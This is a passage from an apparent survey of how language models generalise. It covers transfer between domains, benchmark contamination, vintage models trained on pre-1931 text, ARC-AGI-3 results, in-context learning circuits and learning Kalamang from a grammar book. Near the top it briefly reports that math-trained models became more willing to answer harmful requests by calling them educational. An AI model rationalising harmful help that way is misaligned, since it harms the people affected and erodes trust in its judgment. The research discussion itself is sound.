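The studies have mixed results on whether training on mathematics helps coding, perhaps because "coding" covers different skills. In Zhao and colleagues' pretraining experiments, including mathematics in the data raised scores on competitive programming problems by up to 37 percent but lowered scores on a test of working out what a given program does by 17 percent.

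### Trained conduct

Ren and colleagues' models also became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes reasoning that the purpose was educational, so training on mathematics can change conduct as well as skill. Good conduct can also carry over to quite different situations, but developers can't yet count on it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of quite different, fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them, and found that identical fine-tuning could then lead to different values. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining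 generalize?* reports that the effects of a similar method tended to disappear after training on reasoning, and did not appear in more realistic tests.

### Breadth and the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2

Dario Amodei thinks transfer depends on how broad the training data is. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalls that GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and that getting better at such text did not help much with other kinds. GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and it began to generalise. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the list with a rough linear regression, although nobody had trained it to do that.

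Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He says the aim is to reach a point where models generalise, not to teach every skill separately. He also says that skills learned on tasks that can be checked automatically already carry over substantially to tasks that can't.

GPT-2 trained on a broader corpus than GPT-1, but its largest version also had about 13 times as many parameters and trained on several times as much text. Any of these changes could have helped. A broad corpus also contains material similar to more of the tests, so a higher score may reflect coverage instead of transfer. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to train two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one on novels and one on text from the whole web, and test both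 on subjects that appear in neither collection.

The experiments above only partly support the idea that what models learn through reinforcement learning carries over to other subjects. Training on one checkable subject often helps with another, but *Breaking Barriers* found no gain in subjects that depend on knowledge. Its models had trained only on mathematics and code, so the result doesn't rule out Amodei's prediction that training on a much wider range of tasks would carry further.

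### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different tests and found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences among models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation, and a higher score on any listed benchmark raises it.

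It is tempting to read this number as a general ability that carries over to every subject. But the same pattern could arise with no transfer at all. Suppose each score is the sum of a developer's overall resources, s, and something specific to that test, e, which is unrelated to s and to every other test. If s and e vary equally on all tests, the correlation between any two is

r = Var(s)/(Var(s) + Var(e))

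where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs from model to model. If resources account for 68 percent of the variation in each score, the correlation is 0.68. In this example, a developer with more money simply buys better data for mathematics, coding and everything else.

Release dates have a similar effect. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores on benchmarks that cover many years of models will correlate. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger. And a larger model predicts all kinds of text better, even if learning one subject doesn't help it with any other.

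Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which there is one underlying ability, with a "contingent" world, in which developers must work on each ability separately. It finds a little evidence for the contingent view in a second, much weaker pattern, which separates models that are good at computer tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the computer-task end were all versions of Claude from 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic was concentrating on coding agents. That work had apparently not made them equally strong in mathematics. But the pattern was only borderline statistically significant, and a difference in emphasis could exist alongside a good deal of transfer.

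Correlations among finished models can't show how much learning carries over between domains, because developers improve many things at once. Experiments that change the training in one domain and leave the rest alone are more informative. Those described above found transfer, but it was uneven, often stronger in one direction than the other, and sometimes negative. Such uneven transfer seems unlikely to make scores rise together so consistently by itself, so much of the common factor probably comes from larger models and from developers covering every domain. If so, progress can still be broad, but much of it will still require developers to work on one subject at a time.

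## Tests on material the training data could not contain

The experiments in the previous section controlled what each model trained on, but outsiders testing a finished commercial model can't. Such a model was trained on tens of trillions of tokens, which may include worked solutions to the test questions, so a high score reveals little about how well it applies what it learned to new problems.

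Developers try to remove test questions from their training text, mostly by searching for passages that share long runs of characters or words with a question. This misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded questions in the data behind Olmo 3, whose training text is public. They searched all of its post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data, and had another model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76 percent of a set of CodeForces contest problems. No single standard method removed more than 6.5 percent of these duplicates.

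To measure how duplicates of test problems in training data affect scores, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half. Even when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real corpora, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them. A model can thus improve on unseen questions just by training on questions of the same type.

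The team defines duplicates broadly, including any training example that poses a more general version of the problem or supplies the key idea. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a problem most programming students encounter. By this definition, students who had seen it in a textbook would count as contaminated too. The 100 percent figure therefore partly reflects how common the exercises are.

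Researchers have three main ways to test a model on material its training data could not contain. They can train the model on text that predates the subject of the test, change the rules of a familiar task, or invent new puzzles and keep them private.

### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, so prompting is a poor substitute for a vintage model.

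In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a vintage model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and compute.

Python did not exist in 1930, so the team tested whether such models could learn it from a prompt. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models the problems in HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, with a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

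The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a model that mostly copies its examples with slight variations might also make that change once in 100 attempts.

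These results come from talkie, a weak model by current standards, whose corpus is less than 1 percent of the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie scored 49.8 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. The largest GPT-2, released in 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8 percent. So talkie's failures at Python don't show what a vintage model of today's size could do.

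On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor transcription of scanned old text may explain part of the remaining gap. In the team's experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 percent.

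In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both models on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. The base version of talkie gave the highest probability to the right answer on 39.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the twin on 18.2 percent. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0 and 34.1 percent. Each model did better than the other on text from its own period, so much of the twin's lead on modern tests probably comes from having read more relevant material.

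Keeping later text out of the corpus is difficult because some documents carry the wrong date and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name the American president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The larger version could give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leaks like these won't teach a model Python, but they could spoil a test of whether it can anticipate later events.

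Stricter filtering leaves less text. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913 and a corpus of only 54 billion tokens. They fine-tuned it on answers restricted to words from the historical source passages and a short list of function words, to keep out a modern model's vocabulary. TypewriterLM scored 36.1 percent on HellaSwag.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were planning to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer. They also estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model at the level of the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so its successor had apparently not come out yet.

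A larger vintage model could help show whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues attribute this question to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The nearest attempt so far is GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the developer used reinforcement learning to train it on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. The model has to reason about why that physics fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test.

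This is much easier than discovering a theory, because somebody who knew the later physics had already picked out the observations that mattered. The model's training data may also include some later text. According to the card for a sister model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

An easier approach is to change a familiar task so that a memorised answer is wrong. In an early study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave models tasks such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10, and found that accuracy dropped substantially. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar drop in small models trained with reinforcement learning. When the questions contained rules that contradicted ordinary facts, accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent in a model with 7 billion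 parameters and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent in one with 3 billion. The models often ignored the new rules and reasoned from what they had learned in training.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people on letter puzzles. For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", then "g h" should change to "g i". They gave these puzzles to 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four language models, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek, and finally in an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. They gave both the people and the models the order of the letters or symbols beforehand.

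| Average share correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did equally well in all three alphabets, while every model got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. In a press release from the University of Amsterdam, Stevenson said that even young children understand that an alphabet is an ordered sequence, and that AI models "lack this abstract insight".

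The procedure probably made the models look worse than they were. Stevenson and colleagues allowed them only 10 tokens per answer, which left no room to write out any steps. A child can count along the list of symbols before answering. The models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order, but they struggled to find the symbol just before a given symbol, or the one two places after it. They might have done better at this if they had been able to count along the list in writing.

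Newer models that write out their reasoning have done much better on a similar test. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each model 1,200 problems based on a scrambled alphabet. Half involved neighbouring letters, and half involved letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
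| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in an earlier study solved 51.5 percent of the harder kind. Four of the five models did better, and GLM-5.3 did much worse. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score on neighbouring letters dropped to 89.3 percent. These results refute the idea that language models inherently can't handle an unfamiliar alphabet. They are weaker evidence of general reasoning, because Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and researchers had been publishing puzzles of this type for years. By 2026, developers could have trained their models on many of them.

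Rare programming languages offer a similar test. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, posed the same 80 problems in ordinary languages and in five deliberately awkward ones, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved all the problems in Python or JavaScript but only 0 to 11 percent in the awkward languages. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported that models working as coding agents could adapt to four of these languages by writing programs that generate the required code. A person might do the same, since writing Brainfuck by hand is tedious. A model's score therefore depends heavily on whether it can use tools, as well as on how well its knowledge of Python transfers.

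Some unusual tasks remain hard even for recent models. In retrograde chess, the solver must work out how a position could have arisen under the ordinary rules. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 12 such tasks, twice each. It failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. It rejected legal histories and treated temporary obstructions as permanent. Pricope suspects that the web contains too few explanations of this kind of reasoning. That may be right, but the puzzles' difficulty alone could explain the failures. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need equally difficult problems with many worked examples online.

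### ARC-AGI

The best-known new puzzles are those in the ARC-AGI series, which the foundation ARC Prize runs. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, has 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player must experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps others back for testing.

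ARC Prize's results page gives these scores, among others:

| Model | Date of result (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
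| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |

Scores on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, rose very quickly. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In July, as The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 percent, and by early September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent.

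The table also shows that success on one kind of puzzle is a poor predictor of success on another. Inkling 2 Small and GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 96 percent on the first version and under 8 percent on the third. Models that can learn a rule from a few finished examples evidently can't always find one by exploring a game.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended on what it retained between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent, at a cost of about $26,000, when the model kept only the notes it wrote. With OpenAI's own system, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, the best score was 99.9 percent, at a cost of about $19,000.

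ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's better run cost at least about $170 per game, which assumes the test used all 110 games outside the public set. But the model needed less practice than people did. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

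The number of actions a player needs to learn a new game is a measure of sample efficiency, and the model does this learning in context. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra is at least as efficient as an ordinary person at learning small games. The count leaves out reasoning, however, and the model may do far more of it per action than a person does. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

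ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100 percent solvable by people, meaning that at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions with 458 members of the public. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42 percent, ended in a complete solution. To score 100 percent, a model must beat every level about as efficiently as the median player who completed it, which is a higher standard than the average participant met.

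The baseline for ARC-AGI-2 has the same weakness. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the listed human score of 100 percent means two or more people solved each task at least in part. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks in the set used for the leaderboard.

A common objection to ARC-AGI is that it tests visual priors as much as learning. A person looking at a coloured grid immediately sees objects, edges, symmetry and movement, while a language model may receive the same grid as rows of numbers. ARC Prize says the games assume only "core knowledge priors", but people already have these priors, while a model has to acquire them. The video-game experiment in the section on human learners shows how much such priors can matter.

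So a low score could mean that a model sees poorly, and this may have caused some of the early failures. Poor vision can't explain the recent high scores, but the objection does affect how they compare with people's. A fairer comparison would also give people the games as tables of numbers, or with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, and count how many actions they needed.

High scores could also come from practice on similar games. Developers can see from the 25 public games what the private ones are like, and can generate thousands more like them for reinforcement learning. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, but Spiesberger and colleagues' results show how much a model can gain on unseen questions from training on others of the same type. Outsiders can't tell how much of this training the leading developers did.

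### Whether models can leave their training distribution

Some researchers argue that language models only interpolate, meaning that they recombine what their training data contains and can't go beyond it. Whether an experiment could refute this depends on what counts as the training distribution.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) state the claim unusually formally in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They represent the training data as points in a space and take its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. For the numbers 1 and 3 on a line, the hull includes 2 but not 4. They place a task beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it needs an output outside the hull, causal reasoning that the model hasn't learned from its data, or information from after the training cutoff.

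Kimuya and colleagues don't fix the space. They ask for "an appropriate vector space" and suggest token embeddings or other features. In the first section's example, a model trained only on three-digit sums is given a twelve-digit one. If each sum is a point whose coordinates are the two numbers, the twelve-digit sum lies far outside the hull. If the features instead describe a single column of the calculation, with two digits and a carry, the training data already contains every column the model needs, and the whole task lies inside the hull. So a critic can choose the first description when the model fails and the second when it succeeds.

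They also define any output of a model as a recombination or interpolation of patterns within its training boundary, so no result could count against the claim that models do nothing else. The leading models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, but under this definition those proofs are recombinations because a model produced them.

In an experiment in the same paper, Kimuya and colleagues had a language model write scripts to generate measurements from a short circuit with diodes, and compared the output with real measurements. The generated voltages and currents fitted Ohm's law almost perfectly, with errors around 10^−17 ohms, while the real ones had errors of about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. Giving the model a detailed description of the procedure didn't fix the problems. This is a good reason not to trust invented data. But any simulation that leaves out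 measurement noise, even one written by a physicist, would fit the law that closely, so the near-perfect fit isn't evidence of a limit on what language models can learn.

Researchers can test a claim about distribution if they say in advance which data they mean and what would count as outside it. The strictest claim, that a model can do nothing its training text doesn't demonstrate, looks false. Talkie, which was trained on text from before computers, wrote a few correct Python programs, though the programs were trivial and the prompt supplied examples. The weaker claim that models do worse on tasks that are rare in their training data has much better support. It fits the scores in awkward programming languages and the finding that models recall frequent facts more reliably than rare ones.

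How steep that decline is in current models is unclear. Within a year or two, scores on tests with scrambled alphabets and unfamiliar games rose from below the human baseline to well above it. Either better reasoning or training on similar puzzles could explain the rise. Spiesberger and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested a language model on material kept strictly separate from its training data, with the separation verified against the full training data. Testing a large vintage model would come close to this standard if its developers published the corpus and let others search it for leaks.

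## Learning from examples inside the prompt

GPT-6 Astra learned new games in fewer actions than a typical successful player, without any change to its parameters. It learned only from its context, which contained a record of its own moves and their results. The simplest form of this in-context learning uses a few worked examples, and researchers can now trace much of what happens inside a model when it learns from them.

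### How a prompt can teach a task

Suppose a prompt lists four sentences, each followed by an invented label, and ends with an unlabelled one:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The train was on time | mip |
| Someone stole my bag | tov |
| The hotel lost our booking | tov |
| We found a lovely beach | mip |
| The room was filthy | ? |

The answer is "tov". Pretraining can't have taught the model what the labels mean, because they mean nothing outside this prompt.

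The model finds the answer through attention, the operation that lets a transformer use earlier tokens. From each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of every earlier token, then copies in a weighted mix of their values v. Leaving out a scaling constant,

weight on token i = e^(q·kᵢ) / Σ e^(q·kⱼ)

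output = Σ weightᵢ × vᵢ

Each layer has many attention heads, which make such comparisons separately. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how they solve tasks like this one in three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Qwen3-4B, the main steps are:

1. In the middle layers, about 20 heads copy the class of each sentence (here, good or bad news) to the label that follows it. The model's representation of the label then contains both the label and the class.
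2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
3. In the upper layers, about 90 heads compare that class with the classes stored at the labels. The class serves as the key and the label as the value, so these heads mostly copy the label that went with bad news.

If a matching class scores 2 and a non-matching one scores 0, each "tov" gets a weight of 44 percent and each "mip" 6 percent, so the copied mix is 88 percent "tov". The parameters that turn tokens into queries, keys and values don't change. The link between "tov" and bad news exists only in the keys and values computed from this prompt.

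Gao and Gao tested this account by moving pieces of the computation between nearly identical prompts. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt flipped the answer, and moving only the upper-layer values at the label tokens reproduced 86 percent of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the upper-layer keys accounted for about 82 percent of the effect. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed almost nothing. The study covers only tasks with two labels and at most 12 examples, so longer instructions may work differently.

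### Copying a token and representing a task

An earlier explanation relied on simpler copying. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat" using two attention heads. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. At the second "cat", the other head finds the token that followed "cat" earlier, "sat", and raises its probability. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this second head an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

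Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early on, just as the models became much better at using their context. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

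Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different attention heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, then tested the models on tasks with ten examples each. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. Adding that output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

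The two teams had measured different abilities. Induction heads mattered more for loss on later tokens, and function-vector heads for task accuracy. Copying can still be essential when the task is to continue a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models did no better than chance on such a task without their induction heads. The two mechanisms are also related, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

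### Choosing a known task or fitting a new rule

There are two main accounts of what examples in a prompt do. They might help the model identify which of the many tasks it already knows is relevant, or the model might have learned a general procedure for fitting a rule to examples. The accounts make different predictions about whether the model can learn a rule that never appeared in training.

Linear regression gives a clean test because the best possible version of each strategy is known. Suppose a model has trained only on the rules y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt gives the values of y for x = 1 and x = 2. A learner that selects among known rules weights each one by how well it fits:

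weight ∝ e^(−squared error/2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. A learner that fits a new rule can use ridge regression, which estimates the multiplier w as

w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

With σ² at 0.25 and examples that happen to contain no noise, their predictions for x = 3 are:

| True rule | Correct answer | Selecting a known rule | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3x, in the training data | 9 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
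| y = 5x, new | 15 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

Selection is more accurate on familiar rules but fails on the new one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a version of the task with eight multipliers and varied the number of different rules in the training data. With up to about 64 rules, the models behaved like the selecting learner and did badly on new rules. With more rules, they behaved more like ridge regression.

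The switch came between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. With fewer rules, more training on the same set made the models behave more as if they were selecting among those rules, while with more rules it made them better at rules they had never seen. With 32,768 rules, a model in the standard setup saw about 3,900 sequences for each rule, and selection would still have given a lower training loss. So selection can't fully explain how models learn from examples in the prompt, at least for regression.

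*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found the same two strategies in three kinds of artificial task. It explains the switch as a trade-off, in which selection fits the training data better but becomes more complex with every task the model has to store. At intermediate levels of task diversity, a model first learns the general procedure, then loses it while memorising the training tasks.

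Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on random sequences from different sources, in which each state depended on the one before. They found separate circuits for recognising a known source and for estimating the statistics of a new one, which takes a longer prompt. They also found evidence of a second, higher threshold in the number of sources, above which a network can't store them all and never stops generalising.

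These networks are tiny, and each learns one kind of problem. A language model probably both selects tasks it has already learned and learns new things from the prompt. Function vectors look like a way of selecting a task. The labels "mip" and "tov" require the model to learn which label means good news and which means bad, though it can already distinguish the two kinds of news.

### Why slow training can produce a fast learner

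Pretraining lowers the loss on late tokens partly by making the model better at using early ones. For example, a character's name on page ten is easier to predict if the model can look it up on page one. Over many training steps, updates that improve such lookups build general mechanisms for comparing and copying, so a prompt only has to supply the material to compare.

Earlier learning also reduces how much information the examples have to provide. If a model already separates good news from bad and recognises that this is the relevant distinction, matching two labels to two classes takes one bit. The LessWrong essay on human learning similarly argues that fast learning depends largely on the representations a learner starts with.

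The experiments suggest that the training text has to contain many different tasks, so that memorising them all is difficult, and that evidence about a task has to appear early enough in a passage to help with what follows. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's training data met both conditions in an extreme form, with a new random system in every sequence. Raventós and colleagues found that models needed fewer tasks before they generalised when weight decay was stronger, and more when the network was larger.

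Longer training passages may slow the formation of induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time before an induction head appeared in a simplified transformer grew with the square of the context length.

### How performance grows with the number of examples

In Raventós and colleagues' regression task, even an ideal learner must estimate eight unknown multipliers. Roughly half of its initial uncertainty remains after four examples, and about 4 percent remains after 15. The first few examples therefore help far more than later ones.

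Language models often show a similar pattern, though the number of examples they need varies with the model and the task. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that Gemma 2-2B, a small model, needed up to ten examples to match larger models at completing abstract three-token patterns. Gao and Gao found one possible reason for diminishing returns. Each attention head that copies labels has a roughly fixed amount of attention to divide among matching examples, so each additional match leaves less for the others.

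*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment in teaching a model an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With few examples, learning from the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding examples to the prompt changed performance little, whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more data. But the experiment tested only one procedure, and the paper cites other studies in which hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt improved results on difficult tasks.

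### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web. Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of it in 2022, and Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the book to test whether a model could learn to translate Kalamang from reference material in its prompt. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with a reference translation, from 0 to 100.

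*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that the original system scored 45.8 from English into Kalamang. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, later scored 59.1, above the human score. The human comparison is weak, however. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the person may have learned from the test sentences along the way.

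Aycock and colleagues then split the book into translated examples and grammatical explanations, and gave different parts to the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their measure, chrF++, also reflects word order, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
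| The book's translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The rest of the book, mainly explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five relevant sentences for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Almost all the benefit came from the translated examples. A few hundred words of well-chosen examples produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test vocabulary that each prompt contained, and they found no significant additional benefit from the explanations.

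Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, found much the same with a 4-billion-parameter model trained to use such materials. Removing the dictionary lowered its chrF score for translation into Kalamang by 8.4 points, removing the example sentences lowered it by 7.3, and removing the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5. But each prompt had just two grammar passages, selected by how much text they shared with the sentence to be translated, so some of them may not have explained the construction needed to translate it.

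Both studies leave open whether models can learn grammar from a description. Aycock and colleagues found that Gemini was better at telling correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones when they added a long list of Kalamang and English grammatical features from a linguistic database to the translated examples. Both studies used models that are weak by current standards. Repeating the test with newer models is harder, because Visser's book is freely available and may be in their training data. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) says that frontier models still can't translate Kalamang unaided, but the score it cites dates from 2024.

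### The same facts in the prompt and in the parameters

A model can use a fact in its prompt more flexibly than the same fact learned through fine-tuning. Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one identifying Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The models could not name her when given the description, a failure known as the reversal curse.

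Next-token prediction is a likely explanation. Training on a sentence that begins with the name makes the description more probable after the name, but does not directly make the name more probable after the description. If the sentence is in the prompt, attention can match the description and retrieve the name from the same sentence.

Lampinen and colleagues compared the two ways of learning on the same data, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned one copy on Berglund's 3,600 training examples and gave another copy the whole set in its prompt. Each model then had to choose the right celebrity from four names. The model with the examples in its prompt scored close to 100 percent, while the fine-tuned model scored close to zero.

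The fine-tuned model scored near zero, while random guessing would score 25 percent, so a failure to link descriptions back to names doesn't fully explain the result. Some celebrities' names had appeared after their descriptions in training, and the model always preferred those names, whatever the question. The score therefore exaggerates the model's failure to reverse what it had learned, although it clearly hadn't learned to do so.

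Three other datasets used nonsense words to rule out help from pretraining:

- With 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples, the prompt still worked better for reversals, but by less.
- With 69 logical arguments, fine-tuning gave some correct conclusions and the prompt gave many more.
- With 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, the prompt was moderately better overall. It helped very little when the only fact given about a category was the larger group it belonged to. Fine-tuning achieved some reversals here, perhaps because related facts in other articles pointed to the same answer.

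Whether examples work better in the prompt than in fine-tuning also depends on the model. On some of the tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Aycock and colleagues found a similar exception in translation. A specialised model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the book's sentences for an hour on one chip, scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. But Gemini itself did worse after fine-tuning on those sentences than with them in its prompt.

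### The limits of long prompts

A model loses what it learned from a prompt when the context ends, and a summary may not preserve enough of it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse at the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept only its own notes.

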